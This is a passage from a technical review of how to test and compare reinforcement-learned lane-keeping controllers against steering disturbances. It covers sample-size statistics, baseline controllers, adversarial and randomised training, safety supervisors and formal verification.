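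A tester can avoid these problems by scoring only the seconds around each pulse, taking the largest error in each run before averaging, and reporting the number of lane departures separately.

### How many runs a claim needs

A perfect record over a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a controller recovers in all of n independent runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its recovery rate is

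lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the recovery rate at which n recoveries in a row would have a 5% chance. For example, if the true rate were 47%, four in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

| Runs, all recovered | Lower bound on the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement-learned policies and reports that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% takes 59 failure-free runs. To show a recovery rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails, or 628 if two fail.

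Comparing two controllers can take hundreds of runs. If their true recovery rates are 80% and 90%, a tester needs about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites an example with 20 runs per policy. One policy's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than the other's, but there was still a more than 10% chance that it was the worse policy.

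Comparing two controllers takes fewer runs if both are given identical pulses. Suppose that out of 100 pulses, both recover from 80, both fail on 12, and A alone recovers from the other 8. If the recovery rates of 88% and 80% came from separate sets of runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the controllers were equally good, all 8 pulses on which they differed would favour the same controller less than 1% of the time.

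Graded scores help too, because a pass or fail discards most of what happened in a run. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test for robot policies that uses any score between 0 and 1 and lets the tester stop early. A running total starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from the earlier results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a tester who sees it reach 20 can stop and call the new policy better. With ξ at 1 and a steady lead of 0.5, that takes eight pairs. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs. Stopping early is not safe with the formula for the lower bound, which assumes that the tester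 chose n in advance.

For lane keeping, the score could be 1 minus the peak lateral error divided by 0.85 m, with zero for any run in which the car leaves the lane. This graded score shows a difference between two policies in fewer runs than the recovery rate does, but it cannot replace the recovery rate because a high average can hide a failure. A policy that scores 0.9 in nine runs and leaves the lane in the tenth averages 0.81, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 0.5 every time and never leaves the lane.

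### When repeated runs are not independent

All these numbers assume independent runs. Thirty identical pulses at one place on the road are not independent tests of how the controller handles roads in general, since the lane markings, bend and camera view are the same each time. In a simulator that repeats runs exactly, the second run adds nothing at all. A common approximation for the number of independent runs is

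effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of repeats at each place and ρ the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a controller recovers in all 300 runs, made up of 30 repeats at each of ten places. If repeats always give the same result, the tester has ten independent results, and the lower bound is 74% instead of 99%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts.

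When a drive includes several pulses, the car may still be settling from one when the next arrives, so the pulses can also affect each other's results. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has the same problem when a job starts from the state the previous job left behind. It recommends treating the whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs. A lane-keeping test can do the same, or reset the car to a fresh starting state before each pulse.

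Training adds another source of chance. Reinforcement learning starts from random network parameters and tries random actions, so the same method can produce a robust policy with one random seed and a fragile one with another. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, distinguishes these training seeds from the seeds that set the starting conditions of each test run. A thousand test runs of one trained policy can show a great deal about that policy, but they count as only one result for the training method. If a tester trains five policies with different seeds and all five meet the standard, the lower bound on the share of training runs that would meet it is only 55%.

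## Comparing controllers in simulation

If a policy recovers from 80% of a set of steering pulses, the policy may be good or the pulses may just be easy. To find out, a tester can give the same pulses to a baseline controller, either a conventional one or one trained differently.

### Four common baselines

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller steers against the lateral error e and its rate of change:

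wheel angle = −k_p · e − k_d · (rate of change of e)

The engineer chooses the gains k_p and k_d. The k_p term steers the car back towards the centre, and the k_d term straightens the car as it approaches. Adding a term for the running total of the error turns this controller into the PID controller described earlier. Gains that work at one speed can fail at another. In the kinematic model, a wheel angle δ accelerates the car sideways at v² · δ / L, so the same correction is 25 times as strong at 100 km/h as at 20 km/h.

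The Stanley path tracker takes speed into account. Its usual form is

wheel angle = −heading error − arctan(k · e / v)

where k is a gain and e is the lateral error at the front axle. The controller steers back by the full heading error and adds an angle for the lateral error, which shrinks as the car goes faster. After the 1-degree pulse at 100 km/h, it would command more than 3 degrees of steering. The kinematic model puts the resulting sideways acceleration at over 15 m/s², well beyond the grip of the tyres. At motorway speeds, a Stanley baseline therefore needs a steering limit or a smaller weight on the heading error.

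Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead. At each step, it uses a model of the car to find the sequence of steering commands with the lowest predicted cost. It applies only the first command, then plans again at the next step. Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, built one for a simulated car at 15 m/s. It looks 0.75 seconds ahead and minimises the sum over 15 steps of

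14 e₁² + 5 e₂² + v_y² + 2 r² + 0.06 δ² + 1.5 (change in δ)²

where e₁ is the lateral error, e₂ the heading error, v_y the sideways speed and r the yaw rate. The controller also obeys two hard limits: the wheel angle stays within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) and changes by at most 0.15 radians per step. MPC needs no training, but its plans are only as good as its model of the car.

Some versions also estimate disturbances. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) describes one that attributes the difference between the car's predicted and measured positions to an outside disturbance and steers to cancel it. It plans as if the disturbance will stay constant, which suits a long bend or misaligned steering. After a short pulse, however, it could keep steering against a disturbance that has already ended, so it may be a weaker baseline in a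 pulse test than a simpler controller.

Comparing the controller with an imitation-learned policy helps show whether reinforcement learning itself improves recovery. The two policies should have the same network and sensors and be trained on the same roads, since a mismatch in any of these could also explain a difference in recovery.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Each controller should start from the same state, at the same speed and on the same road, and receive the same pulse. If the pulse overrides the controller's steering, the cars also begin their recoveries from the same state.

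Comparing controllers across speeds needs particular care if the baseline was tuned at only one speed. Wu and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learned lane controller with a combination of MPC and PID in CARLA. The combined controller tracked acceptably at the speed it was tuned for but left the track at others, while the learned policy had trained over a cycle of changing speeds. The comparison shows that this baseline was badly tuned for the test. A PID controller with separate gains for each speed might have done much better.

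Controllers should also have the same information. An MPC normally receives the shape of the road ahead, while many learned policies receive only the current errors. In *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, Sabaa and Emam (2026) gave a reinforcement-learned policy a preview of the road and added energy use to its reward. Its root-mean-square lateral error fell from 0.459 to 0.314 m. Because they made both changes together, the drop can't be attributed to the preview alone, but it shows how much a policy's score can depend on its setup.

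A comparison can favour one controller even when both have the same information. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports push tests on a simulated quadrotor whose thrusters had lost or gained up to 20% of their normal force. The reinforcement-learned policy had not trained with this fault, and the MPC had no information about it. The policy recovered from considerable pushes, while the MPC failed in almost every test. The paper notes that an MPC that estimates the fault would probably do much better, so the result is stronger evidence against an MPC with a wrong model than against MPC in general.

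Differences in how fast controllers can turn the wheels are easy to miss. Tatari's MPC needs six steps to move the wheels from one extreme to the other. The learned policy, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), can do so in one, although its reward discourages large changes. From a start 0.2 m off-centre with a heading error of 0.05 radians, SAC had a root-mean-square lateral error of 0.0167 m, 41% lower than MPC and 48% lower than PID. Some of that lead may come from SAC's ability to steer faster. A tester can avoid this problem by applying the same rate limit to every controller's steering commands before they reach the simulated wheels.

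The policy was also unreliable, despite its lower error. Tatari describes cases at the edge of the training range in which it steered to its limit in the wrong direction. Mixing its commands with the MPC's reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalise, because controllers need different kinds of work. Tatari tried 243 combinations of weights for the MPC and trained the SAC policy five times with different random seeds, for 150,000 steps each. This is a reasonable attempt at balance, although the MPC's weights were chosen on a single starting state. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes another good approach, which is to give the MPC the simulator's vehicle model and an objective as close as possible to the policy's. This produced the paper's fastest MPC.

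Comparing controllers after equal training time can be unfair if one needs longer to learn. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained policies with and without memory for 100,000 steps each on a cart-pole task. Without noise, the standard policy scored nearly 500, and the policy with memory scored 229 points lower, possibly only because it needed longer training.

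Calculation time also matters, because a simulator can pause while a slow controller calculates, but a real car keeps moving. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a lap took 664 seconds of running time with the MPC-PID controller and 145 seconds with the learned policy. If a controller takes longer than one control step to calculate a command, the simulator should apply that command late.

### What the cart-pole study found

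The most systematic comparison of disturbances is the 2022 cart-pole study by Glossop and colleagues. Two of its four reinforcement-learning policies were trained with standard methods, PPO and SAC. The other two were trained against disturbances from adversaries, a single adversary for RARL and a group for RAP.

The tests used five disturbance shapes at three injection points. Each policy ran 25 evaluation episodes of up to 250 steps, and each step scored between 0 and 1 depending on how close the cart and pole were to their target.

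| Shape | Force on the pole | Force added to the action | False observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Scores fall steadily for all | Small effect, RAP slightly ahead | Small effect, PPO best at high levels |
| Step | Large drop, RARL slightly ahead | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 newtons, SAC fails early | Large drop, PPO best |
| Two-step impulse | Sharp failure, PPO best | Sharp failure, RAP fails first | Almost no effect, even at very high values |
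| Sawtooth wave | Low scores for all | PPO best, SAC weaker | Scores soon fall to zero |
| Triangle wave | Similar to the sawtooth, SAC slightly worse | Similar to the sawtooth | Scores fall to zero even sooner |

The policies trained against adversaries had no consistent advantage. PPO, a standard method, was best or close to best in most of the table.

The scores have two weaknesses. All evaluation episodes started from the same state, so 25 runs with the same impulse are nearly identical unless the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The score is also an average over only the steps a run lasted, so if the pole falls and ends the run early, the missing steps do not lower the score.

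### Why brief false observations did little harm

Glossop and colleagues conclude that the policies were more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations. The impulse results seem to contradict this, since brief forces on the action made the policies fail sharply, while brief false observations hardly affected them.

The overall pattern described in the conclusion holds for both kinds of wave, where false observations ruined every policy and forces on the action did less harm. The impulse is an exception, probably because a policy's output has a maximum. An impulse of false observations can at worst make the policy push at full force in the wrong direction for two steps, after which the observations are correct again and the policy can recover. A force added by the tester has no maximum, so the tester can increase it until the pole falls. Unlike an impulse, a wave of false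 observations never ends, so the policy cannot recover.

A policy that fails suddenly can still be robust, because it may score almost perfectly until the disturbance is large. To say which injection point is more dangerous, a tester would need to compare the disturbance sizes at which failure begins. The study doesn't allow a direct comparison, because it measured forces in newtons and false observations in metres, radians and their rates of change.

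Brief false observations may be much more dangerous in a car. The MathWorks lane keeper makes ten decisions a second and can steer up to 15 degrees. Two wrong decisions in a row at full steering would last 0.2 seconds and, at 15 m/s, would require more than twice the sideways grip available on a dry road. A controller that makes a hundred decisions a second would make the same two mistakes in 0.02 seconds, before the wheels had turned far.

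### From a cart-pole to a car

Cart-pole balancing and lane keeping have a similar structure. A cart-pole policy observes a position, an angle and their rates of change, and a lane keeper can use the lateral error, the heading error and their rates. Each policy controls two errors with one command. Cart-pole tests also take little compute, so they are useful for checking a test method and for finding out whether a policy's ranking depends on the shape of the disturbance.

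However, errors grow faster in a cart-pole than in a car. Once a half-metre pole with its weight at the top starts to fall, its lean roughly triples every quarter of a second, whereas a car with straight wheels and a small heading error drifts sideways at a constant speed. A policy that reacts too late to keep the pole upright might still react in time to keep the car in its lane. The cart-pole is simpler in other ways, since it has no tyres that lose grip, no bends and no camera, and its dynamics do not change with road speed.

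Rankings of training methods may not carry over either. Glossop and colleagues also tested policies on a simulated quadrotor. A PPO policy trained with varied physical properties was the most robust on most cart-pole tests but had no clear advantage on the quadrotor. WCPG and RAAC, two methods designed to avoid bad outcomes, ranked in opposite order on the two tasks. A cart-pole result is therefore weak evidence about which method will steer a car best.

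### An override test of two imitation-learned drivers

In 2024, Popov and colleagues ran a test much closer to lane keeping, but both of their policies used imitation learning. One used plain behaviour cloning. The other trained with a world model, a network that predicts how the driving situation will change after each action. During training, the world model generated situations missing from the recordings, and the policy learned to steer back towards situations the expert had been in.

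The comparison was well matched in one respect, because the behaviour-cloning policy used the same network as the other controller when driving and differed only in training. It was trained without a world model or random sampling of the predicted situations.

The researchers manually overrode each policy in CARLA with a 30-degree steering command to the left or right for 300 milliseconds, then returned control to the policy. On a route with two right-angle turns, the behaviour-cloning policy recovered from the first disturbance but hit the guardrail after the second. The world-model policy finished the route despite many disturbances. In other runs, it returned to normal driving after the override pushed the car onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic.

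This demonstration does not give a recovery rate. The published example shows one route, and the manual overrides may not have come at the same moments for both policies. The behaviour-cloning policy also drove poorly to begin with. In a separate test in one CARLA town, it completed 30% of its routes without a crash, against 80% for the world-model policy, so a crash after a disturbance could have happened anyway. Repeating the route many times for each policy without disturbances would show how much the override added to the risk of a crash.

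The size of the disturbance is uncertain too. At 20 km/h, the override would turn a typical car by about 20 degrees if it applied to the road wheels, but by little more than 1 degree if it applied to a steering wheel with a 15-to-1 ratio. The larger value seems more likely because cars ended up on the pavement.

### Recovering from a skid

Ilie and colleagues provide the best numerical comparison of a reinforcement-learning driver with conventional controllers. Their simulated tests start with the car already out of control. The table groups the starting states by whether the Stanley controller recovered from them.

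| Controller | Recoveries from all 294 states | From the 38 that Stanley recovered from | From the other 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| MPC | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Racing, then recovery training | 109 | 37 | 72 |
| Racing only | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Recovery training only, wider starts | 87 | 36 | 51 |
| Recovery training only, range widened in stages | 92 | 36 | 56 |

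The best policy recovered from 186.8% more states than the Stanley controller. The percentage is large partly because Stanley recovered from so few states, and the best policy still failed on 185 of the 294. It recovered from 16% more states than the policy that had only recovery training.

The Stanley controller rarely recovered unless the car was already rotating out of its slide. The policies that had raced also recovered from many states in which the car's rotation was making the slide worse.

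Both conventional controllers were at a disadvantage. Stanley only steered, and its target speed stayed at the initial value, while the learned policies could choose their speed. The MPC also controlled speed, but it used a simpler tyre model because the full one was too slow to compute. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim to beat the best MPC for drifting. Fixing the learned policy's speed too would show how much of its advantage comes from steering.

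The comparisons between learned policies avoid these handicaps and suggest that racing practice helps, but the policy with racing practice leads the one with recovery training alone by only 15 states. Since both policies faced the same states, this lead is statistically clear only if their results differed on fewer than about 60 states. Training with a different seed might also change the counts. The best policy trained for 120 million steps on racing and then 50 million on recovery, so the comparison isolates the value of racing only if the other policy also trained for 170 million steps.

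The grid of starting states also provides little evidence about ordinary lane keeping. Its sideslip values are about 27 degrees apart and its yaw rates about 250 degrees per second apart, so the state of a car just after a mild steering pulse falls between the centre of the grid and the next points out. Only six states have neither sideslip nor rotation. Two of these also have no heading error, so they appear to meet the definition of recovery before the controller acts. Only the other four, each with a heading error of about 10 degrees, resemble the result of a moderate disturbance.

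### The missing test

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found no simulation study that applies a brief steering pulse to a lane-keeping controller trained with reinforcement learning and measures how well the controller recovers. Such a study may exist in a journal or a company's records, but the published evidence is thin. Researchers have instead tested related disturbances.

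Several of these tests use random noise. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) describes 100 simulated lane-keeping runs with noise that represents changes in road curvature. A controller optimised only for performance reached unsafe sideways speeds, while one trained with safety limits stayed within those limits. Such noise acts at every step, so the car never has an undisturbed period to recover.

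| Study | System tested | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Policy controlling only acceleration, simulated | False observations |
| *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* | Driving policies, simulated | False observations |
| Wu and colleagues | Lane controller, simulated | Random errors in the path to follow |
| *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* | Lane keeper, simulated | Random noise |
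| Tatari | Lane controller, simulated | Offset starts, random noise and less stiff tyres |
| Aghdasian and colleagues | Lane keepers, simulated | Snow and low friction |
| Lemmel and colleagues | Line follower, small physical car | Permanent shift in steering |
| Ilie and colleagues | Recovery policy, simulated | Starts with the car out of control |

Aghdasian and colleagues used an adversary to alter the steering during training, but their published simulation tests measured lane keeping on snowy roads.

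Tatari's simulation would need few additions to run the missing test, because it already includes a PID controller, a tuned MPC and five trained policies on the same car at the same speed. A tester could give every controller the same steering rate limit, let the car settle in the lane centre and override the steering for 0.3 seconds. With that car's tyre and axle values, a pulse of about 4 degrees would change its heading by 0.1 radians, the largest heading error at the start of a training episode. Pulses from 1 to 8 degrees would therefore test the policies inside and outside the range of starting errors used in training, although the largest pulses would need a nonlinear tyre model.

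## Making a controller more robust and retesting it fairly

If a policy fails the steering-pulse test, its developers can retrain it under harder conditions or add a conventional controller that limits its commands. Either remedy can make ordinary driving worse, and some published improvements come from tests that closely resembled the training, so the retest also needs careful design.

### Varied starts and varied cars

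The simplest change is to start training episodes from worse positions. To prepare for steering pulses, these starts should include rotation and turned wheels as well as lateral and heading errors. A developer can apply many pulses to an uncorrected car in the simulator, record its state at the end of each pulse, and start training episodes from those states. Wider starts don't guarantee better recovery, however. In the skid tests of Ilie and colleagues, they led to slightly fewer recoveries than narrower ones, and practice at racing helped more.

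Domain randomisation varies the machine instead of its position. For a lane keeper, the simulator could draw a new tyre grip, axle distance and actuator delay for each episode, so that the policy cannot rely on one exact response to its steering. Glossop and colleagues tried this with PPO on the cart-pole by varying the length of the pole and the masses of the pole and cart. The table compares standard PPO with the version trained on the widest ranges, where a lower error is better:

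| Test | Error of standard PPO | Error with varied physics |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Lengths and masses 1.5 times the normal values | 17.3 | 0.18 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Random force on the pole | 20.6 | 1.5 |

Training did not include the random force, yet the policy's error under that force fell by more than 90%. Its error without disturbances rose slightly. On the simulated quadrotor, the same method never reached a low error in training, possibly because its ranges were badly tuned for the harder task.

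### Random disturbances in training

Another option is to disturb the policy at random while it learns. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP, one of their adversarially trained methods, with several levels of random noise and tested each policy at several levels. Policies trained with little or no noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Action noise during training made no clear difference until it reached certain high levels, where scores dropped sharply. With observation noise, scores fell almost to zero. Training with random forces on the pole helped slightly when the test forces were also large, but scores stayed far below those of an undisturbed policy.

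The researchers extended PPO's training with random forces from one million steps to two million, in case it had needed more time. The policies still got worse. The researchers suggest that the policy could not learn the cart-pole's behaviour and the noise at the same time.

This result is weaker evidence against training with pulses. Because noise largely cancels out, a policy trained with it gets little practice correcting the large errors that a pulse leaves. Codevilla and colleagues collected such corrections for a driver trained by imitation learning, but none of the reinforcement-learning studies in this section trained a lane keeper on discrete steering pulses.

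### An adversary that learns with the policy

Random disturbances rarely hit a policy's weak points, but an adversary can learn where they are. Developers usually train the policy to score well against a fixed adversary, then train the adversary to lower the fixed policy's score, and repeat this many times.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two ways for the adversary to alter the policy's commands. Both are forms of action-robust training. In the override form,

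applied command = adversary's command with probability α, and the policy's command otherwise

The mixed form computes every command as a weighted average of the adversary's action, with a fixed weight α, and the policy's action, with weight 1 − α. Aghdasian and colleagues later used this form for their lane keepers.

In both forms, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected score against the worst adversary allowed by α. Tessler and colleagues compare the override form to someone suddenly pushing a robot, and the mixed form to a constant force, such as extra weight.

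For a lane keeper, the mixed form resembles a steering bias that the policy can counteract. Suppose the wheels can turn 15 degrees either way and α is 0.1. An adversary that always commands full left shifts the wheels 1.5 degrees to the left, and the policy can cancel this by commanding about 1.7 degrees to the right.

The override form is closer to a sudden steering fault, but most of its overrides are very short, because the simulator makes a new random choice at every step. The chance that an override of at least k steps begins at any given step is

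(1 − α) · α^k

With α at 0.1 and 20 decisions a second, an override of 0.3 seconds or more lasts at least six steps and occurs about once in 15 hours of simulated driving. At ten decisions a second, an override that long needs only three steps and occurs about every two minutes. A developer who wants the controller to practice with longer pulses should start overrides less often and hold each one for several steps. For example, at 20 decisions a second, starting an override with probability 0.5% at each step and holding it for 2 to 10 steps would give a pulse of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds roughly every ten seconds.

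Tessler and colleagues tested both forms on simulated robots in MuJoCo. They chose the settings on a one-legged hopping robot, using five training seeds for each combination. The override form worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The mixed form often scored well too, but small changes to its settings could drastically change the result. With the chosen settings, both forms beat standard training on most of the other robots. This was true both without disturbances and when random actions sometimes replaced the policy's.

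Pole balancing was an exception. The override form did worse than standard training on this task, which resembles lane keeping more closely than hopping does. The researchers suggest that the settings chosen for the hopper did not suit pole balancing, or that the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn to balance at all.

### Adversarial steering in a driving simulator

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied adversarial training to a simulated car that kept or changed lanes on an empty, straight road. The policy controlled acceleration and could turn the wheels up to 20 degrees either way. The adversary acted at every 0.05-second step and could add up to 20% of the maximum to each command, which is 4 degrees for steering. The tests also used continual disturbances,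 so the study did not measure recovery from discrete steering pulses.

Ma and colleagues trained one standard policy and four adversarial ones. Two of the four faced an adversary whose reward was the exact opposite of the policy's. Such an adversary nearly always gains most from the strongest possible disturbances. The policy may then become too cautious, get stuck at a low level of performance early in training, or learn to handle only the largest disturbances. To discourage unnecessary force, the adversaries of the other two policies received a bonus of 3 for each of the two disturbances that stayed below its limit.

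The two policies in each pair also used different training methods. One trained against the latest adversary (RARL). The other used neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which each side trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour.

For each policy, Ma and colleagues compared the average reward over 500 runs with the failure rate, the share of runs in which the car left the road. In one test, they limited how fast the car itself could steer to 4.5 degrees per 0.05 seconds, to imitate a physical car, and separately added random disturbances. All four adversarial policies earned less reward than the standard one, and many also failed more often. Only NFSP with the bonus failed less often than the standard policy, and its reward was slightly lower.

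NFSP with the bonus also did best when each finished policy faced a new adversary trained against it. It never left the road, while the standard policy started well but got worse quickly as the new adversary learned. This is encouraging for that one combination, but the study trained only one network for each method, so part of the ranking may be due to chance.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* also argues against adversaries that simply oppose the policy's reward. A driving reward usually includes speed and comfort, so such an adversary can succeed by making the ride slow or jerky without causing a crash. The study instead rewards its adversary only for collisions, as Wei and colleagues did with the adversary they limited to a few critical moments. To protect ordinary driving, the study also constrains the policy to avoid risky actions when its observations are correct and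 to choose similar actions with and without the disturbance. The policy controlled only acceleration, so the benefit for steering is untested.

### Action-robust training on snowy roads

The December 2025 snow study by Aghdasian and colleagues used the mixed form with α at 0.1. They trained lane keepers in CARLA with a tyre-road friction coefficient of 0.6, artificial snowflakes and missing lane markings. They then tested them on 50 random routes with the friction lowered to 0.5:

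| Training method | Root-mean-square error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (DDPG) | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| Action-robust | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| Action-robust, with memory | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| Action-robust, with camera images and attention | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

Only the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of action-robust training, which reduced the error by 19%, because the last two policies also have different networks. It is not entirely clear what the error measures. Aghdasian and colleagues describe it as how closely the car follows the lane centre, but their formula subtracts the true lateral position from a predicted one, which would measure errors in perception.

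The tests contained no steering pulses. Lower friction weakens every correction throughout the drive, whereas a pulse causes a sudden heading error even when the tyres grip normally. The results also omit lane-departure counts and the spread across training seeds. They support action-robust training for following a slippery lane more accurately, but they don't show that it improves recovery from steering pulses.

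### A recovery module that the policy had not trained with

In July 2026, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, reported that a recovery aid can make a policy worse. Their rule-based module took over when a simulated car had collided, left the road or stood still for too long. It tried a fixed set of manoeuvres in turn, some of them in reverse. It was not designed to correct steering pulses. The table gives averages over 20 episodes on a straight road:

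| Measure | Policy alone | Module added | Module added, policy retrained with a module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 92.4 | −44.3 | 50.7 |
| Distance | 36.1 m | 22.3 m | 38.8 m |
| Speed | 4.4 km/h | 2.8 km/h | 4.8 km/h |
| Time stalled | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Time off the road | 46% | 37% | 32% |

Fatima and colleagues explain that the original policy often repeated the actions that had stalled the car, so the module had to step in again. The retrained policy avoided some of this repetition, but it had also received up to 2,000 extra training episodes and a different reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from practising with the module. Even after retraining, the car earned less reward on the straight road than the original policy did alone, and its collisions rose from 0.85 to about 3.95 per episode. Retraining helped more at a T-junction, where the original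 policy was stalled two-thirds of the time.

### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a robust policy. Each study mostly tested its policies on the kind of disturbance used in training, where policies tend to do best. In the cart-pole study, the policy trained against forces on the pole withstood such forces better than standard PPO. With one setting, its error under a random force was 8.1, compared with 20.1 for PPO, but its error without disturbance was 3.0, compared with 0.2. RAP, which trained against disturbed actions, was hardly better than PPO when a force acted on the pole.

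The standard policies in these studies also differed in how much variation their training included. Glossop and colleagues started every training episode from a random state and used PPO, which tries slightly random actions as it learns. Their training therefore already included correcting small action errors before they added any noise. Tessler's and Aghdasian's groups compared their methods with DDPG. Its network always gives the same command for the same observation, so developers have to add randomness to its actions during training. An adversary can supply some of this variation. Tessler and colleagues found that their override form beat standard training even when they left out the usual added randomness. Action-robust training may therefore help DDPG more than PPO, although none of these studies tested this directly.

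The adversary's strength also matters, because the policy learns little from a weak adversary and a strong one can stop it from learning the task. The right strength may differ between a hopping robot and a car, and between driving at 50 km/h and at 100 km/h.

The recovery module's poor results fit this pattern, because the module put the policy in situations its training had not covered. The lesson is to train a policy with any recovery aid it will have on the road, then test the two together.

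### A conventional controller that limits the policy

A supervisor can restrict a learned policy without retraining it. Lelkó and Németh (2025), in *Safe Robust Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Indoor Vehicles*, built one around a simple proportional controller:

safe command = −(P₁ · lateral error + P₂ · heading error)

The supervisor passes on the policy's command unchanged if it differs from the safe command by no more than a chosen limit Δ. Otherwise, it applies the nearest command within that limit. A smaller Δ gives the policy less freedom and keeps the car's behaviour closer to that of the proportional controller.

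Lelkó and Németh treat the policy's influence as a bounded disturbance to the proportional controller. With that controller alone, the lateral error e on a straight path obeys

e″ + (v · P₂ / L) · e′ + (v² · P₁ / L) · e = 0

where e′ is the rate of change of e and e″ the rate at which e′ changes. If the car drives forward and both gains are positive, the error dies away, and a bounded disturbance can produce only a bounded error. This holds whatever the network does, which is the main attraction of the method.

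The guarantee depends on the kinematic model with small angles, which leaves out tyre slip, delays and steering limits. Even a bounded error can be too large for the lane. If the policy always steers as far to one side as the supervisor allows, the car settles Δ / P₁ from the centre. With P₁ at 4 degrees per metre, a Δ of 3 degrees gives an offset of 0.75 m, and the car from the worked example would just stay in its lane. A Δ of 4 degrees gives 1 m, and the car would cross the line.

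The supervisor is most useful when a pulse has pushed the car into a state unlike those the policy was trained on. With the same gain and Δ at 3 degrees, the safe command for a car parallel to the lane but 1 m left of the centre is 4 degrees to the right, so the car will be steered at least 1 degree to the right whatever the policy outputs. These gains would suit a car at 30 km/h. At 100 km/h, 4 degrees of steering would need far more grip than the tyres have, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

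Like a steering limit, the supervisor will reduce a large pulse added at the policy's output but cannot block one added further downstream. A tester should try both injection points and record how often the supervisor changes the command. Otherwise, the tester could credit the wrong component for a good result, a mistake that the GPS rule could have caused in the tests by Wong and colleagues.

Lelkó and Németh tested how fast their controllers could complete laps, but not how well they recovered from steering pulses. In simulation, the reinforcement-learning policy took 22.2 seconds per lap alone and 22.7 with a supervisor, while the proportional controller took 28.4. In a test with a small physical car on a track marked with cones, the policy alone left the track on its second lap. The supervised policy completed both laps but took 9.5% longer per lap.

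### What formal verification covers

A test checks a finite number of disturbances, whereas formal verification tries to prove that no disturbance within stated limits can cause a failure. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that makes such proofs easier. The method considers every observation within a distance ε of the true one and calculates a set containing every command the policy could give in response. Training rewards good performance and penalises large sets, so the policy learns to respond similarly to similar observations.

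After training, verification software takes the machine's possible starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach next. The software repeats this step until the end of the chosen period. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe under the stated assumptions. The sets also include some states the machine cannot reach, so a failed proof does not mean the policy is unsafe.

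Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, two versions of a quadrotor and a navigation task, with five training seeds. They could verify their policies for observation errors up to nine times as large as they could for policies trained with other methods. Policies trained against a particular adversary did better against that adversary, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of standard policies. On the navigation task, one verification program took about 2 seconds to check a policy trained with the new method and 423 seconds to check a standard one.

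These proofs cover false observations, not uncommanded steering. The same kind of analysis could in principle cover all pulse shapes within set limits at once, if the model included every possible steering error of up to, say, 1 degree for 0.3 seconds. But the method needs equations for the car and a bound on every uncertainty, and the proof may not hold if the car behaves differently from its equations. The method could realistically be applied to a lane keeper that observes its lateral and heading errors. For one that steers from camera images, it would also need a reliable model of the camera image at every possible position.

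The most robust policies also paid a price in undisturbed tests. One quadrotor policy reached its target more slowly than the standard policy.

### Holding back disturbances for the retest

A policy trained on 0.3-second rectangular pulses should recover from them, so the retest has to show whether it learned to recover in general or only from those pulses. This matters most when the pulses are additive and the policy has memory, because the policy could then learn to counter-steer for exactly 0.3 seconds. If a pulse lasted only 0.1 seconds, the rest of the counter-steering would push the car off course.

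The developers should therefore choose some disturbances before training and never use them for training or for adjusting settings such as α. A possible division for the example car at 100 km/h is:

| | Used in training | Held back for the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Rectangular | Triangular and raised cosine |
| Size | 0.25 to 0.75 degrees | 1 and 1.25 degrees |
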